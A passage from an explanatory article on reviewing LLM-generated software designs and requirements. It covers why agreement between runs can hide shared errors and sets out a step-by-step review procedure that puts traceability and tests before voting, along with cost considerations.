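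Hall and Eiers also had the LLM rewrite the 12 requirements until all five translations agreed. Their agreement shows only that the new wording is clear. The LLM could have chosen the wrong limit for 200 mL/min, and the translations would still have agreed, so a person has to approve the rewritten text.

A requirement can also be ambiguous without causing any disagreement. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a task to delete "repeating" connections from a list. This could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once or keeping one of each. All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept one of each and failed the example included in the task. Because the programs agreed, comparing them could not reveal the error, but running the example did.

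### A review procedure

These results suggest checking designs against the requirements before counting votes. Voting then has a smaller role and comes last in the steps below.

1. **Trace the requirements.** For each requirement, list the elements that meet it. This is called traceability. A requirement with no elements reveals an omission, and an element with no requirement, such as `Reservation`, may be an invention. An LLM can help with a first pass. *MCeT* (2025) describes a tool that compares a sequence diagram with its requirements several times and keeps the problems that half the responses mention.
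2. **Run every available test.** Check well-formedness, and try examples from the client, such as two members borrowing different copies of one title. A design that fails a valid example is wrong however many runs agree with it. *BeSpec* (2026) applies this order to code by removing programs that fail the given examples before ranking the others.
3. **Check the riskier unanimous elements.** Classes that the requirements name need only a quick look. Elements that they merely imply need a closer one, as do multiplicities, ownership and anything that affects money, safety or personal data. If all ten runs tie each account to exactly one customer, someone should find the sentence that says so.
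4. **Send the split elements to a reviewer**, with the most common first and the relevant requirement beside each. The reviewer decides whether the options would make the system behave differently for its users. If not, a designer can choose and record the reason.
5. **Ask the client when the options do change behaviour and the text does not settle which is right.** If the text does settle it, the minority or the majority has made a mistake, and no question is needed. A designer may also need facts from the client, such as how often interest rules change.
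6. **Prefer a reversible option if nobody can answer.** *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends restricting coding agents to reversible actions in this situation. For a design, this could mean choosing the structure that would be cheapest to change later.
7. **Use typicality or voting for what remains.** They are suitable for choosing between designs that have passed the earlier steps, or for settling names such as `Copy` and `BookCopy`.

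In the library example, the first step is enough to choose a design. A1 and A3 don't handle multiple copies, B1 doesn't handle fines, and A2 doesn't handle either. Only B2 remains, so its lower similarity score no longer matters.

### Costs and unusual designs

Generating extra designs is usually cheap, but a reviewer's time can cost far more. Kanamarlapudi and K report a cost of $0.08 per design, so ten cost $0.80. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each of the 183 items in the pool of security requirements, the review would take about six hours, and most of the items would be invalid. Generating no more designs once the votes settle saves money, and sorting items by votes lets a reviewer with limited time start with those most likely to be valid.

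Checking questions also takes extra runs. CONTRA writes six programs for every question that reaches its last check. A version that checks each question only just before asking it cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. Its combined score for finding necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones stayed within two percentage points of the original's for three models, but fell from 50% to 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

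Voting also tends to discard good ideas that are rare. If a model produces a sound but unusual structure in 10% of its runs, the structure has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs, but it will win a majority in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten runs. The most typical design will rarely contain it either. To avoid overlooking such ideas, a team can ask the reviewer to read the least typical design that meets all the requirements as well as the most typical one.
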